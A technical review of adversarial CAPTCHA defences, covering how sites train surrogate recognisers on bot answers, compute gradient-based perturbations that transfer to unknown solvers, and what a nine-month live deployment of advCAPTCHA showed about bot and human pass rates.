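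A few wrong labels probably do little damage. Oliynyk and colleagues tested defences that change about 1% of the labels a target returns, and in most cases the copy's performance fell by no more than 1%. A much higher error rate had a large effect in Salman and Bicakci's simulation. Two solvers processed the same images in the same order, but one learned from correct labels and the other from the labels of a vision–language model that was right about 70% of the time. The first ended up with a gradient alignment of 0.42 with the site's surrogate, and the second with 0.02. In that simulation the faulty labels went to the solver rather than the surrogate, and a machine made the errors. Still, a surrogate could lose alignment in the same way when a large share of the "solver" answers it learns from come from people.

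Training on fewer answers that more certainly came from the solver is therefore probably better than training on everything, at least once the site has enough of them. The dynamic rule for λ doesn't protect against contamination by human answers, because it depends on the surrogate's accuracy on the original challenges. Human answers are mostly correct, so a contaminated surrogate would stay accurate even as it became less like the solver.

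### Other ways to learn from a target's responses

Several older methods also use the target's responses to improve a surrogate. They differ in which inputs they send to the target and in whether they need confidence scores or only labels, which are all that a solver submits.

Jacobian-based augmentation, which Papernot and colleagues used to make new images for their surrogate, needs only labels. The *Jacobian* is a table of how fast each of the surrogate's outputs changes with each pixel. For every image x in the current set S, the method looks up the label O(x) that the target gave, takes the row of the Jacobian for that label, keeps only the signs, and shifts every pixel by a small step s in the direction of its sign:

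S_next = { x + s · sign(J(x)[O(x)]) : x in S } ∪ S

The surrogate trains from scratch on the whole set in every round, so there is no forgetting to prevent and the method doesn't need the λ in advCAPTCHA's loss. (Papernot and colleagues also use the letter λ, but for the step size s.) When they used steps of 0.1, on pixel values from 0 to 1, 22.35% of the images they later perturbed at a moderate strength fooled the target, compared with 10.82% for steps of 0.3.

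The main difficulty for a CAPTCHA site is that the set of images doubles every round, but the number of bots answering them doesn't. For people who pay per query, Papernot and colleagues suggest extending only a fixed number of randomly chosen images in each round after the first few. Starting from 100 images, doubling for three rounds and then adding 400 in each of the next three would take 2,000 labels instead of 6,400. They report that this doesn't reduce the surrogate's accuracy much. But the method makes near-copies of old pictures, and a site's operator wants to show new ones. advCAPTCHA avoids this problem by using its ordinary perturbed challenges as the queries.

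*Distillation* usually needs confidence scores. It trains a "student" model to match a "teacher" model's probabilities by minimising the cross-entropy −Σ b_k ln f_k, where b_k is the probability that the teacher gives to class k and f_k is the student's. Suppose that the solver gives the last character of 2DUA a probability of 0.51 of being S and 0.48 of being A. A student trained on these scores learns that the solver nearly read the character correctly. A surrogate trained only on the string 2DUS learns to push the probability of S towards 1, because that minimises its loss. This perturbation will then look like a safe success on the surrogate, although a slightly weaker one would have failed against the solver.

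With many answers the site can recover some of this information. If the solver is close to undecided about such characters, it will answer S on some similar challenges and A on others, and a surrogate that fits all of them will have to give the two letters similar probabilities. This is one reason why labels can replace scores if the site makes more queries, a trade-off that *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) describes for model extraction in general. In Oliynyk and colleagues' review of 44 earlier papers, every paper that compared labels with probabilities found that probabilities gave a better copy. Where both versions used the same number of queries on the same photograph task, the gap ranged from about 2 to 35 percentage points.

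When the teacher returns only a label, all but one of the b_k are zero and the cross-entropy reduces to −ln f_y, the usual loss for a labelled image. Distillation is then ordinary supervised learning. Salman and Bicakci make this point about their own solver, in which a fast classifier learns from the labels of a slower vision–language model. advCAPTCHA also retrains its surrogate this way, but with strings as labels and the CTC loss instead of cross-entropy.

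The closest relative of advCAPTCHA's retraining is *dynamic distillation*, which Xiao, Li and colleagues introduced in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (2018). Their system, AdvGAN, trains a network called a generator, G, to produce a perturbation G(x) for any image x in one pass. The generator minimises L_adv + α·L_GAN + β·L_hinge, where α and β are weights:

- L_adv is the surrogate's loss on x + G(x) when the label is the wrong class that the attack aims for. It is small when the surrogate has been fooled. A site that accepts any wrong answer would instead maximise the loss on the correct one.
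- L_GAN = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(x + G(x)))], where E is the average over images, comes from a contest with another network, the discriminator D. D tries to tell real images from perturbed ones, and G tries to make that impossible.
- L_hinge = E[max(0, ‖G(x)‖ − c)] penalises a perturbation only for the amount by which its size exceeds a limit c.

A CAPTCHA site has little need for L_GAN, because its visitors don't mind if a challenge looks altered. *NODE-AdvGAN* (2024) later criticized AdvGAN's perturbations as often excessive and as having limited success in transferring to unseen models. Because visitors tolerate altered challenges, the excess matters less to a site than the limited transfer.

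To attack a model b that they could not inspect, Xiao and colleagues first tried *static* distillation: train a surrogate f once on b's outputs for ordinary images, then train the generator against f. In the dynamic version they alternate. They update the generator against the current surrogate, send the newly perturbed images to b, and update the surrogate on both kinds of image by minimising

E[H(f(x), b(x))] + E[H(f(x + G(x)), b(x + G(x)))]

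where H is the cross-entropy. The share of perturbed images that the target put in the intended wrong class rose for all five targets:

| Target | Static distillation | Dynamic distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, model A | 30.7% | 93.4% |
| Digits, model B | 66.6% | 90.1% |
| Digits, model C | 87.3% | 94.0% |
| Photographs, ResNet | 10.3% | 78.5% |
| Photographs, Wide ResNet | 13.3% | 81.8% |

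This is strong evidence that a target's responses to perturbed images improve a surrogate, and it comes from targeted attacks, where transfer is least reliable. Part of the gain may come from extra queries, since the dynamic version keeps querying the target while the static one trains on a fixed set.

Xiao and colleagues' formula closely resembles advCAPTCHA's loss with λ = 1, except that AdvGAN also queries the target on the ordinary images. advCAPTCHA uses the correct answers to those, which the site already has, so it can use every query for a perturbed challenge. Xiao and colleagues don't specify whether the "output" they distil from the target consists of probabilities or labels. The formula works with either, so a site could use it with a solver's text answers, but the paper's success rates may depend on probabilities, which a solver would never submit. AdvGAN also queries the target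 after each update of the generator. A site that needs a week to identify its bots has to query in a few large batches instead.

### Label-only extraction since 2025

Recent surveys sort extraction methods by what data the copier has. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) treats data from the target's own domain as the most straightforward case and *data-free* extraction, without any real examples, as the hardest. In data-free extraction, the copier invents its queries and uses the target's outputs to refine them, according to *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026). Earlier data-free attacks that used only labels needed between about one million and 20 million queries on a standard collection of small photographs. Oliynyk and colleagues generated images with a diffusion model, chose among them with active learning, and reached about 78.5% accuracy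 with 10,000 queries. That was better than some of the older results and up to about nine percentage points below the best.

A CAPTCHA site has plenty of labelled challenges but has to wait for bots to answer them. It therefore benefits more from recent methods that need fewer queries than from methods that produce a better copy but need millions.

A site with few answers might not want to retrain a whole network. *RobustBlack* (2024) describes BASES, which keeps several surrogates and uses the target's responses only to adjust each one's weight in computing a perturbation. A site could adapt this by training its six candidate architectures once and using the bots' answers to set six weights. Learning so few numbers would take fewer answers, and a stray human answer could do less damage. But a weighted mixture can't learn a mistake that none of its members makes. CGAttack and MCGAttack, which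 *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) summarises, fall between retraining a whole network and adjusting only the weights of a mixture. CGAttack learns a distribution of perturbations in advance, transfers some of its parameters unchanged and updates the rest from the target's responses. MCGAttack trains its generator on many surrogate tasks so that it can adapt to a new target after a few queries.

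CAPTCHA researchers have mostly not used solvers' answers to retrain surrogates. *Defensive Adversarial CAPTCHA* (2025), for example, prepares for unknown solvers by combining the gradients of several models. Zhang and colleagues survey sixteen CAPTCHA methods and describe none of them as learning from the answers of the solvers it is meant to stop.

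## How are perturbations made to carry over to the real solver?

A site can easily fool the surrogate because it can compute the surrogate's gradient. *Robust Text CAPTCHAs Using Adversarial Examples* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) compared four ways of perturbing pictures of single characters. All four reduced the surrogate's accuracy to 0%, but the accuracy of five other models ranged from 2% to 70%, depending on the model and the method. Accuracy on other models is what matters to a site, because the real solver is never the surrogate. Most of the techniques below therefore fit the perturbation less closely to the surrogate so that it also works on models the site has never seen.

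### Raising the surrogate's loss

The site starts from a clean challenge x with the correct answer y and looks for an altered picture x′ that solves

maximise L(x′, y), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

where L is the surrogate's loss (the CTC loss for text), ‖x′ − x‖ is the size of the perturbation and ε is the largest size allowed.

In the earlier two-frame example, the surrogate gave the letter A a probability of 0.6 in the first frame and 0.5 in the second, so P("A") was 0.8 and the loss was 0.223. If a perturbation lowers the two probabilities to 0.2 and 0.1, P("A") falls to 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28 and the loss rises to −ln 0.28 = 1.273. The blank is now more likely than A in both frames, so the simple decoder returns an empty string.

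The text of the paper that introduced advCAPTCHA describes decreasing the CTC loss, but its update formula correctly increases it. The loss is minus the log probability of the correct string, so decreasing it would make the challenge easier for the solver. Decreasing the loss makes sense only in a targeted attack, where the site picks a wrong string such as 7KOM and raises the probability the surrogate assigns to it.

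Random noise doesn't have the same effect as perturbations computed from a gradient. In *A blessing in disguise*, Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2019) tested 77 online workers and a character recogniser on pictures with eight levels of distortion. As random noise increased, people's accuracy fell steadily while the recogniser still performed well. With gradient-based perturbations, the recogniser failed and people's accuracy suffered less.

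There are three standard ways to compute the perturbation, each building on the one before:

- One step: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))
- Iterative: x_{t+1} = x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t, y))
- Momentum: g_{t+1} = μ · g_t + ∇L(x_t, y) / ‖∇L(x_t, y)‖₁, then x_{t+1} = x_t + α · sign(g_{t+1})

The one-step update is the *fast gradient sign method*, or FGSM. It keeps only the sign of each pixel's gradient, because the site can change every pixel by up to ε and the estimated loss rises most when it uses the full amount. If three pixels have gradients of 2, −0.5 and 0.1 and ε is 0.1, the update brightens the first and third by 0.1 and darkens the second by 0.1. The estimated rise in the loss is 0.1 × (2 + 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.26.

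That prediction holds only close to the original picture, so the iterative method takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one. It also cuts any pixel change larger than ε back to ε. Shao and colleagues used ten steps of 0.01 for a limit of 0.1, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

Momentum keeps a running total g of past gradients. It divides each new gradient by the sum of its absolute values, so that no single step dominates, and μ sets how much of the old total is kept. Suppose one pixel's scaled gradient is 0.04, then −0.03, then 0.04. The iterative method would brighten the pixel, darken it and brighten it again. With μ = 1, the running total is 0.04, 0.01 and 0.05, so the momentum method brightens it every time. The hope is that such reversals are specific to the surrogate, while a direction that persists over many steps is more likely to affect other models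 too.

Shao and colleagues' results on the five models that were not the surrogate give only partial support for this:

| Method | Characters still read (range) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 18% to 61% | 48% |
| Iterative | 41% to 70% | 62% |
| Momentum | 34% to 67% | 57% |
| Robust Text CAPTCHA | 2% to 8% | 5% |

The iterative method performed worst of the four, apparently because its extra steps tailored the perturbation to the surrogate. Adding momentum recovered only part of the loss. It also gave mixed results on advCAPTCHA's live site. Even at the one-step average of 48% accuracy per character, a solver would pass about 5% of four-character challenges if errors are independent, more than three times the 1.5% ceiling that Osadchy and colleagues set.

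### How large a change, and where?

The limit ε means little until the site decides how to measure size. Shi and colleagues define three measures, called *norms*:

- L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. A limit on it lets the site alter the whole picture, but only slightly at each point.
- L0 is the number of pixels that change. A limit on it lets the site alter a few pixels as much as it likes.
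- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance: the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

A grey-scale challenge of 192 by 64 pixels has 12,288 pixels. Changing 100 of them by 0.5 gives an L0 of 100, an L∞ of 0.5 and an L2 of 5. Changing every pixel by 0.05 gives an L0 of 12,288, an L∞ of 0.05 and an L2 of about 5.5. The two perturbations have nearly the same L2, but a visitor would see specks in the first and a faint texture in the second.

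The three updates above suit an L∞ limit. For an L0 limit, Shi and colleagues use a greedy method that ranks pixels by their influence on the surrogate's answer, changes the most influential one, and repeats until the surrogate gets the answer wrong.

A *mask* lets the site control where the changes go. It is a grid of ones and zeros that multiplies the perturbation, or the ranking the perturbation comes from, so nothing changes where the mask is zero. Shi and colleagues apply theirs to frequencies instead of pixels. They use a Fourier transform to rewrite the picture as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine. The coarse waves carry the basic shapes of the characters, which people need, so the mask allows changes only to the fine ones. To save time, the method alters the most influential frequency and its neighbours together. It then transforms the result back into a picture. Changing one frequency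 slightly alters pixels all over the picture, so the changes are harder to remove than a few isolated specks.

advCAPTCHA also uses masks to control which parts of a challenge the perturbation may alter, and it has a mixture method that combines perturbations of different kinds. Mixing makes sense because operators' filters don't affect all perturbations equally. When Shi and colleagues forced every pixel to black or white, for instance, the solver recovered almost completely from an L∞ perturbation and hardly at all from an L0 one.

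Shi and colleagues' frequency perturbations transferred almost perfectly between models. The researchers computed perturbations on each of three networks and tested them on the other two and on two older kinds of classifier. These models solved 84% to 96% of unperturbed four-digit challenges, but at most 0.01% of those perturbed using a different model. However, the challenges were rows of separate handwritten digits, and all the solvers did the same ten-way classification and trained on the same kind of data. A CRNN that an operator has trained on a dozen unknown schemes differs much more from a site's surrogate than these models did from one another.

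### Averaging over shifts and scalings

A surrogate reads each character at an exact position, and some perturbations work only there. If the operator's program crops the picture differently or resizes it, the pattern no longer lines up with whatever it was exploiting. Robust Text CAPTCHA, the system that Shao and colleagues built, avoids such fragile patterns by raising an average loss over many shifted and scaled copies of the picture:

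L̃(x′) = Σ_k α_k Σ_{i,j} w_ij · L(T_ij(S_k(x′)), y)

- S_k scales the picture, and the weights α_k add up to 1.
- T_ij shifts the picture by i pixels in one direction and j in the other.
- w_ij = exp(−(i² + j²) / 2σ²) / 2πσ² is a bell-shaped weight, which favours small shifts. With σ = 3, which Shao and colleagues use, a shift of three pixels counts 61% as much as no shift, and a shift of six pixels 14% as much.

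Suppose the site compares two perturbations on three equally weighted copies of a picture, one in the original position and two shifted. Perturbation P has a loss of 5 in the original position and 0.2 in each shifted one, while perturbation Q has a loss of 2 in all three. P is far better on the original picture alone, where it cuts the probability of the correct answer to 0.7%, compared with 13.5% for Q. But Q is better on average, with a mean loss of 2 compared with 1.8 for P. Under P, an operator whose program shifted the picture would still have an 82% chance of getting the right answer.

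The same reasoning applies to different models as well as shifted pictures. A solver whose filters and layer sizes differ from the surrogate's responds to a picture somewhat as the surrogate would respond to a slightly altered copy. A perturbation that depends on exact alignment will probably fail in both cases.

Computing the average directly would be slow, because shifts of up to three pixels in each direction make 49 copies at every scale, and each copy needs its own gradient. Shao and colleagues therefore assume that shifting a picture by a few pixels shifts its gradient by the same amount but doesn't otherwise change it. This lets them replace the average over shifts with a single gradient blurred by a bell-shaped filter. They also assume that small changes of scale leave the gradient unchanged. But then, if the weights add up to 1, averaging over scales just returns the original gradient,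 so the simplified formula, taken literally, makes no use of scaling.

Blurring also removes fine detail from the gradient. Shao and colleagues argue that this helps transfer because neural networks tend to learn coarse patterns before fine ones, so separately trained networks should share more of the coarse ones. Shi and colleagues prefer the reverse, protecting the coarse frequencies to keep characters legible. Robust Text CAPTCHA instead protects legibility by capping the change to each pixel at 0.1. Online workers read 91.25% of four-character challenges correctly, so the cap seems tolerable.

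The attack also uses a form of momentum that evaluates the gradient slightly ahead of the current picture, and it shifts the colour channels at random for variety. Before computing the perturbation, the system makes each character confusing by overlaying it with a wrong one, keeping each pixel of the true character with probability 0.9 and each pixel of the wrong one with probability 0.4. Shao and colleagues found that the five models other than the surrogate read an average of 91% of characters without the overlay or the perturbation, 26% with only the overlay, 7% with only the perturbation and 5% with both.

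The perturbation accounted for most of the attack's effect and transferred far better than the momentum method. But these averages don't isolate the contribution of averaging over shifts, because the perturbation stage combines several changes.

Shao and colleagues also report that solvers read fewer than one challenge in a million. They calculated this from single-character results rather than testing solvers on whole challenges. Their four-character rates equal the one-character rates raised to the fourth power, which assumes that errors are independent. That assumption is doubtful for a CRNN, which carries context along the string. Even if errors are independent, several models exceed one in a million on four characters. AlexNet, an early deep network, would solve about 24 in a million. By the same calculation, the claim holds for six characters.

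### Attacking several recognisers at once

A site can also average over several surrogate models. *A blessing in disguise* describes rCAPTCHA, which combines the outputs of several recognisers and looks for one perturbation that fools them all. Its designers call this "ensemble adversarial training", a confusing name because no recogniser is trained to resist perturbations.

rCAPTCHA has a different objective from the ones above. It assigns each character in the challenge a wrong one, say O for the Q in 7KQM, and minimises

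d(x, x′) + λ · Σ_i [max_{j ≠ t_i} F̃(x′)_j − F̃(x′)_{t_i}]⁺

Here d is the L2 size of the perturbation, and t_i is the wrong character assigned to position i. F̃(x′)_j is the equally weighted average of the recognisers' scores for character j at that position. The bracket measures how far the assigned character's score is below the highest score of any other character, and the ⁺ sets it to zero once the assigned character scores highest. If the assigned character is O, with a score of 4, and Q has 6, the bracket is 2, and with the designers' λ of 20 it adds 40 to the total. Once O scores higher than Q, only the size of the perturbation still counts.

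This keeps the picture clean, but it may also limit transfer. The objective doesn't reward changing the image any further once the surrogates' answer changes, so the perturbation tends to end close to their decision boundary. A solver whose boundary is slightly further away would still read the character correctly. The designers partly compensate by attacking all four characters, even though one error would be enough.

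The transfer test used four recognisers that differed only in their convolutional layers. One of them, mini-GoogLeNet, was left out when computing the perturbations. It solved 7%, 12% and 23% of challenges perturbed against each of the other three alone, and 3% of those perturbed against all three together. The improvement is plausible, but the test used 100 challenges. Three successes in 100 are compatible with a true solve rate from about 0.6% to 8.5%, so the result doesn't establish that the method meets a 1.5% ceiling, or that perturbing against three recognisers works better than perturbing against the best single one.

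Another rCAPTCHA experiment shows how much transfer depends on the surrogate's general design. rCAPTCHA replaced the part of the surrogate that reads a sequence with four separate output layers, one for each character, and used the resulting perturbations against a solver that did read sequences. The solver's success rate fell only from 100% to 95.6% on easy challenges. On medium challenges it fell from 91% to 88%, while people's pass rate fell from 73% to 51%. A perturbation that fails to transfer leaves a site worse off, because human visitors still have to read through it.

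Two surrogates of identical design can differ in which perturbations transfer from them. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) compared a pair that differed in their random starting weights. The experiment used each surrogate to make 100 perturbations of each of 100 small photographs. Whether a perturbation transferred was the same for both surrogates in 80% to 82% of cases, but much of this agreement came from perturbations that transferred from neither. The agreement among "non-zero" cases, which apparently leaves those out, was 14% in one setting and 27% in the other.

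A site that lacks the resources to design several surrogates could still gain by training one design several times from different random starting weights. The main drawback is the extra computing time, since each added surrogate needs its own gradient at every step. rCAPTCHA's designers consider three to five recognisers a good compromise and say that a larger number dilutes the influence of each one.

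### Putting the operator's filter inside the surrogate

Operators often clean a picture before reading it. A common step is *binarisation*, which turns every pixel above a threshold white and every other pixel black. If the surrogate doesn't binarise pictures too, the site may use its whole perturbation allowance on changes that binarisation erases before the picture reaches the solver.

One remedy is to put the same filter in front of the surrogate and compute the gradient through both. This works for blurring, whose output changes smoothly with its input, but not for binarisation. If the threshold is 0.8, raising a pixel from 0.50 to 0.51 doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero and doesn't indicate how the site should change the pixel. At the threshold itself, the output jumps and the gradient doesn't exist.

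rCAPTCHA replaces the jump with a steep but smooth curve:

s(x′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x′ − τ) / ω))

where τ is the threshold, 0.8 in the experiments, and ω sets the steepness, at 0.05. A pixel of 0.75 becomes 0.27 and one of 0.85 becomes 0.73. The slope of the curve is 5 at the threshold and only about 0.05 at a pixel value of 0.5. The gradient therefore concentrates on pixels that a small change could push across the threshold, and nearly ignores those that would end up black or white anyway. rCAPTCHA uses the smooth curve only when it computes the gradient for an update.

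Against a solver that blurred and binarised images, the approximation cut the solve rate on easy challenges from 68.4% to 0%. Shi and colleagues had predicted that allowing for both operations in this way would add so much noise that people could no longer read the characters. In rCAPTCHA's tests, people still read 94% of the easy challenges, down from 99%. Their success rate fell by 8 points at medium difficulty and by 7 at the hard level, where they managed only 56% to begin with. The challenges did become harder for people, but by much less than Shi and colleagues expected, at least with rCAPTCHA's printed characters.

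An approximation helps only if the site has guessed the right filter. The site can't inspect the operator's program, but it could average over several common filters, as Robust Text CAPTCHA averages over shifts. The perturbation would then have to still work after any of them is applied, so it would probably need to be larger.

### Image challenges and the three proxies

With photographs, the choice of surrogate can matter more than the method. Shi and colleagues computed perturbations for image challenges on one network and tested them on others. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, solved 63.8% of the unperturbed challenges. Perturbations from a network called VGG cut this to between 0.1% and 3.1%, depending on the method. Perturbations from NetInNet left it at 10.1% to 20.8%, and those from GoogLeNet at 1.9% to 26.2%. A site wouldn't know in advance that VGG was the right choice,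 which is a good reason to combine several models.

BP-DAC, from *Defensive Adversarial CAPTCHA*, combines three surrogate models, or "proxies". A language model turns a category such as "goldfish" into a short description of a scene, and a *diffusion model* draws the scene by removing noise in many small steps. The system steers the drawing between steps so that the finished picture still looks like a goldfish to people but not to classifiers. The site gets a new picture each time and doesn't need a stock of labelled photographs.

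Each proxy returns a probability for every category, and BP-DAC takes the weighted average:

g = (β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + β₃g₃) / (β₁ + β₂ + β₃)

It then steers the picture so as to lower a loss with two parts:

ℓ = ½ · [ℓ(target) − ℓ(second)]

ℓ(target) is the loss when the label is a chosen wrong category, and ℓ(second) is the loss for the category to which the proxies give the second-highest probability. Suppose that the average gives goldfish 0.7, the second category 0.2 and the target 0.01. The loss is ½ × (4.605 − 1.609) = 1.498. Raising the target's probability lowers it, as one would expect. But because of the minus sign, lowering the probability of the second category lowers it as well.

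The formula as printed steers the picture away from the second category, but the paper's text describes a picture guided towards both categories. The text's version would be the more natural aim for a site, since any wrong answer will do and the second category is usually the easiest one to reach. Either the sign in the formula is a misprint or the explanation is mistaken, so a site that wants to use the method should try both versions.

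According to the paper's text, BP-DAC's perturbed pictures fool classifiers more than 99% of the time in all combinations of models, but its own results include figures as low as 95.4%. For the four classifiers left out of each combination, the results were:

| Proxies | Pictures misread by the classifiers left out |
|---|---|
| ResNet50, SeResNeXt101, GoogLeNet | 97.2% to 99.1% |
| ResNet50, EfficientNet, AlexNet | 97.6% to 98.0% |
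| GoogLeNet, EfficientNet, AlexNet | 95.5% to 97.7% |
| ResNet152, MobileNetV2, AlexNet | 95.4% to 97.2% |
| ResNet152, SeResNeXt101, MobileNetV2 | 99.2% to 99.4% |

These rates are still very high. Only 6 of the 20 reach the 98.5% needed to keep a single-picture challenge within Osadchy and colleagues' ceiling, but a site could ask about two pictures. In the worst case here, the solver read 4.6% of pictures correctly, so it would get both right about 0.2% of the time if its errors were independent.

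A more serious problem is that BP-DAC's procedure queries the classifier it is supposed to fool. After each step, Algorithm 2 in the paper runs the target model on the current picture and stops as soon as the target gets it wrong. The experiment therefore measures how often the procedure can find a picture that fools the target when it can test each attempt on the target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines a transfer attack as one that sends the target no queries while it computes the perturbation. A site can't check each step against the real solver, so it has to use its own models to decide when to stop before it sends the picture out.

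*Defensive Adversarial CAPTCHA* also reports results for DAC, a simpler version that is guided by one known model and stops when that model gives the intended wrong answer. DAC's pictures fooled other classifiers between 61.3% and 89.3% of the time. The experiments differ in too many ways to say how much of BP-DAC's advantage comes from the extra proxies and how much from checking the target. A site that built BP-DAC without the oracle should expect a success rate between the two sets of figures, and it could estimate that rate by testing the pictures on a fourth model of its own that wasn't used to make them.

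### Why do perturbations transfer, and when do they stop?

*RobustBlack* counts at least ten proposed explanations of transfer. Several attribute it to similarity between models, either in their decision boundaries and gradients, as Papernot and colleagues suggested, or in the regions where they misclassify perturbed pictures. If these explanations are right, retraining the surrogate on the solver's answers should help, because it makes the two models behave more alike around the perturbed challenges. Xu and colleagues warn that a surrogate may match its target on ordinary pictures but behave differently on perturbed ones.

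A related explanation is that perturbations carry over better when the surrogate's loss is smooth. If the loss changes abruptly between similar pictures, its gradient poorly predicts how the surrogate will respond to a slightly different picture, and is even less reliable for predicting another model's response. This would explain why averaging over shifted copies helps, and it is also the rationale for using momentum.

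Other researchers study how the parts of a perturbation depend on one another. If a hundred changed pixels fool the surrogate only in combination, a model that responds differently to a few of them may not be fooled. *RobustBlack* cites a finding that perturbations transfer better when their parts interact less. A fourth explanation is that two models trained on similar data come to rely on the same faint patterns, so a perturbation that disturbs those patterns fools both models.

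Some of the explanations fit the CAPTCHA results poorly. One is that perturbations made on simpler or shallower surrogates transfer better to complex models. In Shi and colleagues' image tests, perturbations made on VGG transferred better than those made on the deeper GoogLeNet, but NetInNet, which is shallower than both, was among the worst surrogates. Researchers also disagree about whether a perturbation transfers better when it sits in a flat region, where small further changes barely affect the loss.

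None of these theories lets a site predict whether a given perturbation will fool a given solver. Most of the experiments behind them also used targets that were easy to fool. *RobustBlack* tabulates one representative test for each of ten theories, and in five of those tests the target had no protection. Most of the other targets used an early form of *adversarial training*, in which the model learns from correctly labeled perturbed pictures.

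Perturbations can almost entirely fail to transfer to a model hardened by adversarial training. *RobustBlack* limited changes to 4/255 per pixel, about 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. LGV, one of the strongest transfer methods, fooled an ordinary image classifier 87.39% of the time and a hardened one 2.17% of the time. Running the momentum method for five times as many steps raised its success rate against a hardened model only from 10.52% to 12.67%.

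A CAPTCHA site can make larger changes than that. Robust Text CAPTCHA's limit of 0.1 is more than six times as high. But size alone may not be enough. The study also tried very large perturbations, and only one surrogate-based method exceeded 30% against the hardened model. These tests used photographs in 1,000 categories, so the exact rates are a poor guide to text solvers. Shi and colleagues' results on digits suggest that simple text is much easier to attack.

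Using a hardened surrogate helps in some cases and does harm in others. The share of images that fooled the target changed as follows for two of the methods, BASES and GHOST, which makes many variants of a single surrogate by altering its internal connections:

| Method and target | Ordinary surrogates | Hardened surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| GHOST, ordinary ResNet50 | 49.36% | 17.95% |
| GHOST, hardened Swin-L | 0.53% | 8.16% |
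| BASES, ordinary ResNet50 | 81.08% | 17.94% |
| BASES, hardened Swin-L | 1.26% | 12.55% |

Averaged over all methods, hardened surrogates lowered attack success against the ordinary target by about 35 percentage points and raised it against hardened targets by about 6. A site that prepares for a hardened solver therefore loses much more if the solver is ordinary than it gains if the solver is hardened.

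Retraining the surrogate on the solver's answers might mean the site doesn't have to guess whether it needs a hardened or a fragile surrogate. A hardened solver reads many perturbed challenges correctly, so retraining on its answers amounts to adversarial training and should harden the surrogate too. Retraining on a fragile solver's answers should leave the surrogate fragile. *RobustBlack* did not test surrogates that learn from a target's answers in this way, and its best results against the strongest models suggest that the solver would still read most challenges correctly even if the surrogate were well matched.

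## What did the live deployment show?

Of the systems described so far, only advCAPTCHA has results from real bots trying to get into a website. Its designers ran it for nine months on a government-service site with four-character challenges, and Shi and colleagues published the results in November 2020. They had objected that earlier adversarial CAPTCHAs either needed to know the solver in advance or couldn't adapt when its operators changed it. Unlike researchers who choose the target solver in a laboratory test, the people running the site didn't know which solvers they would face.

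Each experiment used 100,000 perturbed challenges. The designers calculated solve rates only from visitors that the site had identified with high confidence as bots.

### How far did the solve rate fall?

The solve rate fell from 76% to 12% over the trial. The first column of figures in the table below comes from the trial. The other two are calculated from it, assuming that a solver's errors are independent across characters and across challenges.

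| Challenges | Solve rate | Characters read correctly | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76% | 93% | 1.3 |
| Best perturbations | 36% | 77% | 2.8 |
| Surrogate trained on all 12 schemes | 17% | 64% | 5.9 |
| Surrogate retrained on solvers' answers | 12% | 59% | 8.3 |

Retraining on the solvers' answers, the feature that sets advCAPTCHA apart, brought the smallest gain. It lowered the solve rate by 5 percentage points, after perturbing the challenges had lowered it by 40 and training the surrogate on more schemes had lowered it by another 19.

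Percentage points slightly understate the effect of whichever change comes last, because fewer successes remain to prevent. If feedback prevents a fixed share of the remaining successes, it would have taken 11 points off a solve rate of 36% but only 5 off one of 17%. In relative terms, the best perturbations cut the solve rate by 53%, the wider training cut what remained by another 53%, and feedback then cut it by 29%. Feedback still had the smallest effect, but the gap is narrower than in percentage points.

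A site that skipped feedback would have got 59 of the 64 points. It also wouldn't have needed to collect answers, filter out the human ones or balance the retraining loss. That may be reason enough for a small site to skip it. But feedback is supposed to help when operators change their solvers, and a single retraining step provides little evidence of whether it does.

Even a 12% success rate is eight times the 1.5% ceiling that Osadchy and colleagues set. At that rate, a bot that can try ten times would get in 72% of the time. The trial is better evidence that perturbations raise a bot operator's costs than that they keep bots out. If every attempt costs the same, the perturbations made a successful entry about 6.3 times as expensive. That increase could matter to someone creating accounts in bulk but hardly affect someone who needs one valuable login.

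### Which choices mattered?

The surrogate's architecture made little difference on the live site, which agrees with Papernot and colleagues' traffic-sign results but not with their digit experiments. The result suggests that a site can choose whichever reasonable text-recognition model takes the least compute to train. It probably doesn't extend to every architecture, since rCAPTCHA's perturbations transferred poorly to a solver that read characters as a sequence.

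The surrogate's training data mattered much more. Training it on all 12 schemes cut the solve rate by more than half, which supports the idea that the site's bots used general-purpose solvers trained on many sites' challenges. The comparison doesn't prove this, because using 12 schemes presumably also meant more data, and more data of any kind might have helped.

Momentum, the running total of past gradients, helped when the perturbations were small and hurt when they were large. One possible explanation is that a large perturbation limit lets the picture change so much that gradients from early steps no longer point in useful directions at later ones, whereas under a small limit they remain a fair guide. Whatever the reason, a site should choose its momentum setting and perturbation size together. Shao and colleagues compared momentum with the plain iterative method at only one perturbation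 size, so their test could not have revealed the reversal.

### What did it cost people?

People passed 89.8% of ordinary challenges and 85.5% of those perturbed at the strength the designers chose. Their average time rose from 7.5 to 9.6 seconds. Failures rose from 102 to 145 per 1,000 attempts, or about 42%. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, someone who keeps trying until they pass would need about 11.2 seconds on average instead of 8.4.

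That is a small drawback compared with the benefit, if the chosen strength is also the one that produced the 12%. On ordinary challenges, people passed only 1.2 times as often as bots, so the site could infer almost nothing from a correct answer about who had typed it. With the perturbations and the retrained surrogate, people passed about seven times as often as bots.

Given that gap, a site could ask for two correct answers in a row. If every bot had the same 12% chance on each challenge, bots would pass both 1.4% of the time, just under Osadchy and colleagues' ceiling. But people would pass both only 73% of the time and would spend about 19 seconds doing it. Bots' chances also differ, which would raise their success rate. If half used a solver that solved 24% of challenges and half used one that solved none, the average would still be 12%, but bots would pass both 2.9% of the time.

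A site can spare most human visitors these extra failures by showing perturbed challenges only to visitors it already suspects. If a site has a million human visitors and wrongly suspects 1% of them, showing perturbed challenges to those 10,000 people would cause about 430 extra failures on the first attempt, compared with 43,000 if everybody got them.

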